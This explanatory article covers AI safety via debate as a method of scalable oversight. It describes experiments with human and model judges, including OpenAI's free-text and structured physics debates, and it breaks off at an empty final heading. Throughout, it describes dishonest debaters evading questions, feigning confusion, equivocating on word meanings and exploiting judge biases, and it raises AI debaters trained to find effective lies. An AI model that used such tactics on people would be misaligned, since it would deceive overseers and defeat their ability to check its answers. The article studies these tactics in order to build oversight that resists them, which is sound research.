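# Free-text and structured debates, and crowd workers as judges, in AI alignment experiments

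## What is a debate experiment, and what does the judge do in it?

A debate experiment tests a way of supervising artificial intelligence. Two debaters defend different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. The experimenters know the correct answer beforehand. They assign it to one debater (the honest debater) and a wrong answer to the other (the dishonest debater), then measure how often the judge picks the correct one. This share, called judge accuracy, is the main result of most studies in the field. Results so far range from no benefit to a large one, and the experiments differ considerably in how the debaters may argue and who judges.

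The idea grew out of a problem with how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. When they can't, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. For example, a human judge may have to rate a program without being able to tell from reading it whether it will run, according to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

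### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to check answers that people cannot check themselves. Two AI agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, which is the agent that told them the most useful true thing. One agent's win is the other's loss, so a system could learn the game by playing against itself, as Go programs have done. After training, users can skip the debate and read only the opening answers.

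"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which a judge might choose because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The two agents follow a single line of argument instead of listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali. If both are strong players, their choice of this line is evidence about the lines they did not pursue. In theory, with perfect players, a limited judge can use debate to settle questions that are far too large to check directly.

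Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty wins debates and training produces honest agents; otherwise, training produces skilled liars. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. With human judges, it is largely a claim about people, because a correct rebuttal doesn't help if the judge cannot follow it or would rather not believe it.

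The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used programs in place of people. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debaters were two programs that claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels, the classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest program chose the six, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. Neither program could lie about a pixel, which matters because debate needs some evidence that the judge can trust. If two people argue over a coin toss that they never reveal, the judge cannot tell who is right.

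A recent test on people gives more reason for caution. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's speeches to include extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to leave a lasting impression. They then showed one debate each to 369 crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online, recruited through Prolific. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which was wrong as often as it was right. The researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so opponents could not respond to the added rhetoric. They also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models. The experiment therefore shows that rhetoric moves judges, but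 leaves open whether an alert opponent could undo its effect, which is what the 2018 claim is about.

### Why people have played the debaters

In 2019 no language model could debate well enough to be worth judging. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued against waiting for one that could. If two people debate and a third judges, the experiment needs no machine learning, and researchers can start finding out whether people are good enough judges. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge.

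An AI trained to win debates would presumably find the best lies available. A person told to lie for an afternoon may do it badly, out of reluctance or lack of practice, in which case the honest side wins for a reason that has nothing to do with AI. Irving and Askell worried about this particularly with subject experts, who may have practice only in telling the truth. A good result with human debaters can therefore make debate look more reliable than it would be with AI debaters.

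In the game proposed in 2018, each agent picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. Experimenters instead usually make one debater defend a false answer, because two people free to choose might both tell the truth.

Irving and Askell listed what a task needs to be usable in a debate experiment. The experimenter must know the answer, but the judge must not, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, who must still be able to check at least something. A full proof should also be too long to fit into the debate, since otherwise one debater could write it out and the opponent would not matter.

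They also had an intuition that debate might work as an amplifier. A judge above some threshold of ability would get better with the debaters' help, while debaters would learn to exploit a weaker judge's biases. They allowed that the threshold might differ from question to question. If they are right, results from one pool of judges are weak evidence about another.

Language models can now act as the debaters, and several of the experiments below pair them with human judges. UK AISI still recommends human participants for procedures that models cannot yet carry out.

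### Four choices

Experimenters must decide how far to constrain the debaters. In a free-text debate, the debaters write what they like within a length limit, and no rule makes them answer a particular point. In a structured debate, rules fix which claims the debaters state, challenge and concede, and which single claim decides the outcome. Most experiments fall somewhere between these extremes. The debates run by Michael and colleagues look like free text, but both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time so that neither could tailor an opening to the other's. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotes, which the system guarantees are word for word from a text the judge cannot see. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, allowed three rounds and 150 words per argument,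 also with verified quotes. Liu and colleagues prescribed three stages (facts, arguments, rebuttals) and banned new evidence from the last.

A single rule can affect how often the honest side wins. In the 2018 digit game, the honest program won 88.9% of six-pixel games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could benefit from any mistake the judge made. More structured debates may use recursion, in which the debaters start a new round about one disputed claim from the last. They may also use cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, so that the copy's answers cannot adapt to later moves. Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination in 2020, after dishonest debaters in OpenAI's human experiments had won through ambiguous wording.

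Debate experiments also differ in whether the judge may speak. In a static debate, the judge reads a finished transcript. In an interactive debate, the judge can question the debaters or comment while the debate runs. Irving and Askell saw the difference in two informal debates on computer science. In the first, a layperson judge took little part, misread the question, and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. In the second, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged the debate, including people who only read the transcript, picked the honest side. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, but it is plausible that a judge's questions help debaters notice and correct misunderstandings.

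Having the judge interact with the debaters occupies three people at once, whereas any number of judges can read the same transcript. Interaction can also expose the liar through clues other than the quality of the arguments. In an informal game about a hidden photo of a cat or a dog, a judge could ruin the test by asking each player to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, which is easy for the player telling the truth and hard for a human liar. Michael and colleagues found that liars often took longer to write their speeches, so they removed that clue by withholding each pair of speeches until both were in.

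Debate experiments differ in how they recruit, train and pay their judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues recruited 194 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, gave them 90 seconds per question, and paid 15 cents a task plus 40 cents for each correct answer. Michael and colleagues used 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, paid the judges by the hour, and told them the right answer after every debate so that they could improve. Khan and colleagues fall between these two. They recruited 30 people through an annotation platform, trained them, and kept 21. They selected judges by how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, and ignored whether the verdicts were correct, since in real use nobody would know.

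Crowd workers are attractive as judges because they can supply many judgments. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very capable system might take millions or tens of millions of short human interactions, more than a debate team could supply. But a smaller number of careful judgments might be enough if a model were trained to predict human verdicts and judged most debates, as Irving and colleagues had already proposed.

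The last choice is what puts the judge at a disadvantage. Debate is meant for AI systems that reason better than their supervisors. That difference is hard to create in an experiment, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters more information instead, by showing them a text or picture that the judge does not see. Most of the human experiments here use this kind of information gap. It is convenient, but it makes verified quotes unusually powerful, because the judge's main problem is missing evidence and a quote supplies some. A judge who lacks skill may have all the evidence and still not follow the argument. Michael and colleagues state that they did not test that case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to it, because the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer but is weaker than the model it judges.

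### The reading-comprehension questions

In several of these experiments, the hidden text comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built for testing language models. Hired writers read whole articles and stories, mostly science fiction, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and wrote questions with four possible answers. The dataset has 6,737 questions. To find the hard ones, the researchers had five people try each question, with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. Questions that most of them got wrong went into the HARD subset, which has 3,360 questions. On a sample of HARD questions, the majority answer from readers with unlimited time was right 89.1% of the time.

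One question is why a character named Syme accepted a mission with a man named Tate. The correct answer is that he expected to collect a reward along the way. The wrong answers include that he needed a way back to Earth and that he respected Tate. For a debate, experimenters keep the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and assign one to each debater.

Researchers preparing *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark that reuses 202 of the questions, had to correct or delete some because of annotation errors. They also found that a few extracted paragraphs are enough to answer most of the questions, so a single good quote might settle a debate. Michael and colleagues dropped questions that readers had marked as needing only a sentence or two of context. Their debaters still found some answers arguable, and the researchers estimated that a judge could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy.

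### Compared with what?

A judge accuracy means little without a comparison. The simplest is the judge alone, who sees the question and the answers and guesses. Take two invented experiments, each with two possible answers per question:

| Invented experiment | Judge alone | Judge after debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| B | 60% | 60% | none |

Two experiments could both report "60% accuracy with debate" even if debate helped the judges in only one of them. In the other, the judges could have been just as accurate before the debate, perhaps because the wrong answers sounded slightly off. Judges' accuracy before debate does vary in real experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges went from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it. The final score looks poor on its own, but it is a gain of 16.3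 percentage points.

Outperforming a judge who works alone is still a weak test of debate, since almost any information might help the judge. A stricter comparison gives the judge one explanation, from one side only. Michael and colleagues introduced a version called consultancy, in which the judge can also question that side. A single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and gets twice the space per turn so that the total amount of text matches a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge has no reason to trust the one expert available. It is arguably too harsh, as they partly concede, because an ordinary AI assistant may well be right more than half the time.

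Khan and colleagues report that human judges answered 60% of QuALITY questions correctly alone, 78% with consultancy, and 88% with debate. Debate improved accuracy by 28 points over judging alone and by 10 points over consultancy. The 10-point gain is the better guide to what an opponent adds, though it combines the effects of hearing both sides and of refutation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these effects with a variant called double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments for both answers but neither adviser has seen the other's. Any gain from debate over double consultancy comes from refutation, which the 2018 claim depends on.

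Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is, because consultancy can make judges less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered a similar group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. About half of debate's reported 15.2-point advantage came from the drop under consultancy.

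## Why did OpenAI give up free-text debates judged by crowd workers?

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI's Reflection-Humans team ran debates with people as both debaters and judges. Its main researchers were Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. They started with free-text debates and planned to have crowd workers judge them. They dropped this plan within months, mainly because dishonest debaters could too often evade challenges to their arguments, even when able judges could question them.

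Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the purpose of the work in *Writeup* (2020) with the example of a hired physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good each answer looks, the physicist has a reason to be lazy, or to give a wrong answer that sounds right. An AI system that knows more physics than its trainers is in the same position. The team wanted rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts, because such rules might also work for training AI. If it found none, training AI experts on open-ended tasks would probably be hard too.

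### The original plan

OpenAI planned to have debaters take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, or about 60 words. The team would then show the transcripts to Mechanical Turk workers, collect many judgments, and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines.

The easier baseline was how often workers chose the right answer before seeing any information. For the harder baseline, workers would read a single explanation, which might defend the right or the wrong answer. This resembles consultancy, except that workers could not question the adviser.

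### Physics questions

The team tried several kinds of question, including questions about a text that only the debaters could read. It settled on problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book by L. C. Epstein. The problems are short and tricky, range from mechanics to relativity, and require a good understanding of concepts but little mathematics. A judge can know all the facts of a physics problem and still not understand the concepts needed to solve it. The team chose physics partly because it expected people who supervise AI to face unfamiliar and confusing concepts too.

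One of the problems is about melting ice. Physics Forums user neorich describes the book's version in *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*. Three baths are full to the brim, and an iceberg floats in each. One iceberg contains an air bubble, another a pocket of unfrozen water, and the third an iron railway spike. What happens to the water levels when the ice melts?

According to the book, the first two baths stay full and the level in the third goes down. In its explanation of the air bubble, readers imagine moving the bubble to the top of the iceberg. The iceberg's weight stays the same, so it displaces the same amount of water. Popping the bubble changes nothing either. It leaves an ordinary iceberg, and the meltwater takes up the same space that the floating ice did.

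neorich had read this explanation and still believed that the first bath would go down. Air has weight, the argument went, so the air in the bubble must push aside a little water. When the ice melts, the air escapes and the water level falls. The argument sounds careful, but it leaves out the air around the iceberg, which also holds the iceberg up slightly and cancels out the weight of the air in the bubble. A dishonest debater needs arguments like this one, which can persuade an attentive reader who has already seen the right answer.

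Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that smart, attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. The experimenters also had to understand each problem well enough to tell which claims in a debate were true. They avoided problems with a simple, decisive argument for the right answer because they wanted to study cases where the judge has to combine several strands of reasoning. They also avoided formal mathematics because they were already fairly confident that debate would work there.

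Two further requirements came from questions that failed. One question was about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs. Videos clearly show what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. The honest debater could only have pointed to the video, so the debate would not have tested reasoning. Several other questions looked promising until someone prepared the dishonest case and found it quite reasonable, because the question was underspecified.

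The second problem continued after 2019. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes adding a "question-definer", who answers the debaters' questions about what the problem means. The question-definer knows about as much physics as a judge and sees neither the debate nor the answer. Without a question-definer, debaters could spend their time arguing over definitions.

### Better judges did not solve the problem

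At first the team suspected the judges. Mechanical Turk workers try to finish tasks as fast as possible, and the team worried about getting poor data even if it screened for smart workers. It also thought that judges and debaters might need to interact more.

So the team switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour judging. This was the most important result of the early work because it suggested that hurried workers were not the only problem.

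In theory, an honest debater wins by finding the flaw in the other side's argument and focusing the debate on it. A dishonest debater can then use only claims that still look true under close inspection, which should make it hard to argue for a wrong answer. But free-text debates have no rule that keeps debaters on the flaw. Dishonest debaters ignored questions and requests to focus on one part of their argument, pretended to misunderstand, or complained that a question was too vague to answer. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. Many debates ended with both sides repeating slightly different versions of their best point.

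Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about the icebergs in which the honest debater asks the other side to imagine that the ice freezes unevenly, so that its density varies. The debater then asks whether the water level would still stay the same after melting. This looks like a step towards the right answer, because an air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density. If uneven ice makes no difference, it is hard to see why a bubble should.

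Instead of answering, the dishonest debater asks what "the density varying" means and whether the overall density stays constant. The debater then asks the honest debater to explain why the answer is the same for "A and W" (presumably the icebergs with air and with water inside) although their densities differ. According to the write-up, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand in order to stall, and added the new question to take control of the debate.

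This reply can look reasonable to a judge who doesn't know the physics, because people do ask for clarification when a question is unclear, and the new question is a fair one. The honest debater can answer both, but this uses several of the 350 characters and leaves the original question unanswered. If the honest debater insists on an answer first, the judge may wonder which side is being evasive.

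Barnes and colleagues rejected a rule that whoever makes an ambiguous argument loses, because it could also punish honest debaters. Honest claims are often ambiguous, since it takes a lot of text to explain an unfamiliar concept precisely. Punishing evasion has a similar problem, because honest debaters also need to ask for clarification and sometimes have good reason to reject a question.

Dishonest debaters also gained from choosing how to approach the problem. They could break it down in a misleading way, then make only true claims that together led to the wrong answer. The honest debater then had no false statement to point to and had to attack the framework. The team found that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking the other side's case than when they presented their own. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was also concerned about a known imbalance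 between attack and defence in policy debate, a competitive format popular in American schools and universities. The team concluded that both sides should move at the same time, present their own case, and be able to attack the other's.

### Would a perfect reader have done better?

In 2021 Barnes gave Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, much the same explanation as the write-up for why free-text debates failed. One debater makes an argument with a hidden flaw, and the other points it out. The first then dodges the criticism, claims that the real mistake is in the opponent's argument, or pretends that the opponent meant something else.

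Filan asked whether this was just a problem of human comprehension, since a cleverer judge might notice that the criticism was correct and that the other side had dodged it. Barnes thought the problem was more fundamental. She asked him to imagine listening to two physicists discuss a problem he didn't understand. Each says the other has made a mistake. However closely he follows their words, he can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. The physicists know which one is real, so the rules should use the debaters' knowledge to choose what to examine, instead of leaving the judge to guess.

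This is a good reason to expect that attentiveness alone will not make free-text debates work, though it is a weaker argument against judges who can ask questions. They can demand an answer, ask each physicist to explain the alleged mistake more simply, and learn some physics along the way. But the 2019 judges could interact with the debaters, and the debates still failed. An hour may be too short for a layperson to learn enough, or the judges may not have known what to ask.

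Barnes also pointed out that a dishonest debater does not always need to win. The team was just as worried about draws, because a procedure that keeps ending in a draw is useless for training. This makes evasion more dangerous, since a debater who can't defend a wrong answer may still be able to confuse the judge until neither side looks better.

### The 90% standard

After these failures, the team stopped planning statistical comparisons with baselines. It now wanted judges to choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. Some earlier judges had spent about six times as long. The team also wanted the experimenters and participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage.

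The second requirement is subjective, and the people applying it knew the right answers and had helped to design the rules. In theoretical models of debate, honesty wins because of how the game works, and the team included the requirement because they wanted to see the same advantage in practice. A high score alone could come from dishonest debaters arguing badly or from a lucky choice of questions.

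The standard also suited the team because it now mostly tested debates internally, without outside pools of debaters and judges. The researchers ran some debates, looked for a way the dishonest side could win, described the problem as precisely as possible, changed the rules, and started again. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this and that it was more like "fiddling around". In at least one debate she played both sides.

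Testing rules against the 90% standard was faster than comparing averages. Suppose debate raises judge accuracy from 60% to 70%. An experiment would need roughly 350 judgments with debate and 350 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual significance level. A bad set of rules can fail the 90% standard after far fewer debates. If honesty really won 90% of debates, it would lose five or more in a set of ten only about once in 600 sets, so ten debates can be enough to show that the rules need changing. Passing takes longer, because it takes 29 honest wins in a row to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, and more debates if there are any losses.

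Most later studies instead report an average gain in judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues, for example, found that judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a statistically significant difference. Their debates were close to free text, and their judges could question the debaters. The result is good evidence that an opponent helps the judge, but the debates fail OpenAI's standard because the liar won about one in six.

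Judges can be accurate on average even if one dishonest tactic usually fools them. In a hypothetical case, dishonest debaters use five tactics equally often. Four win 5% of the time and the fifth wins 60%, so judges are 84% accurate. If the debaters use only the fifth tactic, accuracy falls to 40%. Human volunteers may never notice which tactic works best, but training rewards an AI debater for finding it.

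Accuracy could exceed 90% despite the same weakness if the human liars rarely used their best tactic. If the rules did succeed, the team therefore planned to try harder to find flaws in them by running more debates, choosing harder questions, asking people inside and outside OpenAI to look for weaknesses, and offering a bounty. Even then, Barnes and colleagues expected to remain unsure whether the rules would work with debaters more skilled than humans.

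The 90% standard has no baseline, so judges who would be right 88% of the time without debate need very little help to meet it. The team reduced this risk by choosing questions that good judges often get wrong. The standard is also pass-or-fail, so rules that raise accuracy from 50% to 80% fail it, although they could be very useful to a supervisor who has nothing better.

The right standard depends on the experiment's purpose. Barnes told Filan that she and, she thought, Christiano mostly did not expect developers to train AI systems with debate itself. They expected something closer to iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by handing parts of them to AI assistants, and a new model then learns to imitate the whole team. Debate is much easier to try out with people because it needs only two debaters and a judge, and she expected a winning dishonest strategy in debate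 to correspond to a problem in amplification. For finding such problems, one reliable way to cheat is more informative than an average. She thought Irving was more inclined to expect developers to use something like debate directly.

### What the failure shows about the judges

The team replaced its judges with people who were more able and more motivated, could interact with the debaters, and spent longer on each debate. Because the team made these changes together and the write-up gives no accuracy figures for either group, it is impossible to tell how much any of them helped.

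The failure shows that better judges with the chance to interact were not enough to make free-text physics debates reliable. Crowd workers may still have made the results worse. For example, accuracy might have been 55% with crowd workers and 80% with the better judges, which would be a large improvement but still short of 90%. Accuracy might also have been the same with both.

Some of the losses may have been the honest debaters' fault. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the judges' errors in their debates to honest debaters missing an important argument or piece of evidence. OpenAI's team seems to have decided that practice mattered. In August 2020 Barnes advertised for people to train as honest debaters at $30 an hour, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. She expected the honest side to win if it understood the answer and had practised "a bit". It is hard to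 say how many of the honest debaters' defeats in 2019 came from the free-text format itself without knowing how much practice they had.

The subject probably mattered as well. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a verified quote could settle what had happened in the story. A quote can't settle whether a physics principle applies. Their result therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because free-text debate can raise average accuracy when the judge mainly lacks evidence and still be unreliable when the judge lacks the concepts.

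Barnes and Christiano later reported that crowd workers recruited as judges through Positly, another platform for finding online participants, also gave low-quality judgments, which they attributed at least partly to inattention or poor critical reasoning. They responded with a short screening test in which judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition kept out people who knew too much physics, since a judge who can solve the problem alone doesn't need the debate.

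The team later returned to using crowd workers, though never to free text as its main format. By the time of her August 2020 advertisement, Barnes had a procedure for selecting good judges on Mechanical Turk. Each judge had five minutes and judged only the final round, after the new rules had narrowed the dispute to a single claim.

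## How does a structured debate work, and which problems does it solve?

OpenAI's team turned to structured debate because dishonest debaters had dodged criticism in free-text debates. In a structured debate, debaters split their arguments into short claims and object to each other's claims. Each new round focuses on one disputed objection, until the dispute is small enough for a judge to settle. Whoever wins the last dispute wins the debate. These rules made evasion harder but gave dishonest debaters a new way to exploit ambiguous wording. The team added cross-examination in response, then ran into a problem that it could not fix by changing the rules.

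### The rules of 2020

At the start of each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues published in 2020, a round goes like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four supporting claims. These claims, plus the claim or objection they support, must fit into 250 characters, or about 40 words.
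2. Each debater reads the other's argument, and both write objections at the same time. All of a debater's objections together must fit into another 250 characters. They can target a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection they have received. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. A debater who challenges an objection accepts that the whole debate may depend on it.
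4. If there is a challenged objection, the debaters start a new round about it.
5. The debate ends when it reaches a fixed depth limit or when nobody has challenged an objection. The judge then decides the last round, and the winner of that round wins the debate.

A debater who receives a good objection can no longer change the subject. They must either accept the criticism or challenge it, and challenging it may take up the next round.

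The rules don't specify who chooses when several objections are challenged. In its tests, the team let the dishonest debater choose, to be conservative. If the honest debater wins even then, they should also win when someone neutral chooses.

The judge decides whether the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. All the rounds are in one document, but the judge should concentrate on the last round and use the others mainly to understand what its claims mean. The arguments and objections in a round total at most 1,000 characters, about 170 words.

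### How many primes are there up to 20?

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater claims there are nine.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
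| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

To support the claim that there are nine primes up to 20, the dishonest debater has to say where they are. There are four between 10 and 20, so a debater who counts those correctly must claim that there are five up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four up to 10, and the second round is about this objection.

Now the dishonest debater has to find five primes up to 10. One way is to claim three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two "between 5 and 10". The second claim is true if "between" includes 5, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, 7 is the only prime in the range.

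The honest debater asks the dishonest debater to define "between 5 and 10" using "greater than", "less than" and "equal to" signs. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and up to 10. This makes the second claim false, so the honest debater objects to it. If the definition had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two claims don't add up to five primes.

The judge only has to check whether there are one or two primes from 6 to 10. In this example the judge could just as easily have counted the primes up to 20. In a real debate the original question would be too hard for the judge, and only the last claim would be easy.

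### What the judge has to assume

Judges are also supposed to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. If judges find strong evidence that a debater has lied, that debater should lose. If the debaters agree on a claim, judges can treat it as true. This assumption makes judging easier, because spotting a lie can take much less work than weighing two whole arguments.

In an experiment, the assumption that one debater is honest holds because the experimenters assign one debater the correct answer. In AI training, both debaters might lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy if the judge prefers an honest debater to any kind of liar more than half the time, however the judge decides between two liars.

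This argument is about the best strategy, which a model still has to learn. Early in training, both debaters may lie often, and a judge who looks only for complete honesty may give no credit for lying less. Barnes and colleagues worried that models might then struggle to learn to debate honestly. A commenter on their post replied that the more blatant liar would probably get caught first, which would give debaters some reason to lie less.

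The researchers were also unsure what a judge should conclude from a concession. They told judges that a conceded objection was more likely than not to be valid, but they were "pretty sure" this was wrong. Debaters also concede for tactical reasons. An honest debater who is already winning may concede a weak objection because it does little harm, while a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to try any objection more likely than that to succeed.

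### One word, two meanings

Recursion takes a claim out of its context and leaves little room to explain it. Dishonest debaters took advantage of this.

Suppose a dishonest debater argues for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. But X has two reasonable readings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. If the honest debater challenges X, the dishonest debater defends the true reading. If the honest debater challenges the step from X to Y, the dishonest debater switches to the reading that implies Y. As Barnes explained to Filan, a judge who sees X in only one of these contexts can easily miss the switch.

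In the debates about the iceberg with the air bubble, for example, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and the water spills over. More of the ice does end up under water once the air is gone, but the bubble no longer pushes water aside, so the total displacement stays the same.

The dishonest debater uses "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air together, depending on which claim the honest debater challenges. If the honest debater challenges the claim that displacement increases, the dishonest debater means the ice alone, which makes the claim true. If the honest debater instead challenges the claim that the water spills over, the dishonest debater means the ice and the air, since the water would have spilled over if their combined displacement had increased.

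The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably. They expected it to work even less well with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

### Cross-examination

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She told Filan that this was impractical because nobody can prepare for every question a hostile opponent might ask. A better idea came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory.

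In cross-examination, a debater asks a question about an earlier statement by the opponent. A copy of the opponent, saved just after writing that statement, answers without knowing which meaning would now help the opponent more. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The debater can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it uses little of the judge's time.

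In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice. If the copy usually says "only the ice", the honest debater challenges the conclusion, because more ice under water doesn't mean the total displacement has grown. If the copy usually says "both", the honest debater challenges the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy gives different answers to the same question, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

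The copy may also refuse to answer. The honest debater can then rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusals as evidence of evasion. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true can't easily rely on that claim later, because the opponent can quote the earlier response.

Barnes and colleagues call their general argument for cross-examination "hand-wavy", and they thought some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the technique. They say cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples but give no figures. They also worried that AI training with it might never settle down, because they suspected the resulting game has no equilibrium. A dishonest model does better if its copies give the same answer it does, but worse if its opponent, which is also a copy, can predict that answer.

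### What debate can do in theory

Part of the case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. In this theoretical version of debate, a fast but limited program replaces the human judge. If someone shows this program an answer and a short proof, it can settle the problems in a class called NP. Irving and colleagues showed that a debate between perfect players lets the same program settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation takes an astronomically long time. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

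Recursion lets the judge settle a dispute about a long calculation by checking a single step. Suppose the dishonest debater gives a wrong result for a calculation with about a million steps, and claims what was in the computer's memory at the halfway point. At least one half of the calculation must contain a mistake, so the honest debater picks that half and asks for the memory contents at its midpoint. After 20 such choices, only one step remains, and the judge can check it.

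The method fails if the memory contents are too long for the transcript. A dishonest debater can then describe them vaguely and later adjust what the description means, as with the iceberg. Cross-examination solves this by letting the honest debater ask an earlier copy of the dishonest debater about one digit at a time. If the copy answers consistently, the dishonest debater has in effect committed to the whole memory without writing it down, and the honest debater can work out which step is wrong. If the answers vary, repeated questions reveal a contradiction.

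With this addition, debate can solve any problem in an even larger class, NEXP. For these problems, a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check step by step, although the proof may be far too long for anyone to read.

Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The argument for cross-examination also assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows. Nobody expected real debaters to meet these assumptions. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that AI debaters would have clever shortcuts for at least some very large problems, and could use debate to justify those shortcuts to a human piece by piece.

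### Cross-examining people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team needed substitutes, one of which was backtracking. If a debater gives an answer that the opponent didn't expect, both return to the round where the disputed wording first appeared. The debater commits to an answer there, and they replay the debate from that point. Once they finish a debate without backtracking, each must have been able to predict the other's answers, which has much the same effect as a commitment. But this depends on good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back.

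The other substitute was to debate in teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate. If a debater suspects that the opponent has changed the meaning of an earlier statement, the opponent's partner comes back, reads the debate up to that statement and answers the same question. The suspicious debater's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from the opponent's partner. If the guess is correct, the suspicious debater's team wins. The idea is that an answer changed to suit the later debate should look different from one given without knowing what happened later.

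Barnes and colleagues had not tested this. A commenter pointed out that a team could win half the time by guessing, so any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should raise a challenge whether or not it suspected anything. By December 2020, Barnes and colleagues had a simpler version in which the partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the questions. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

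Experiments with people can therefore test only an approximation of cross-examination. A partner may misread the notes or honestly disagree, and the judge may then see a contradiction even though nobody lied.

### Further repairs

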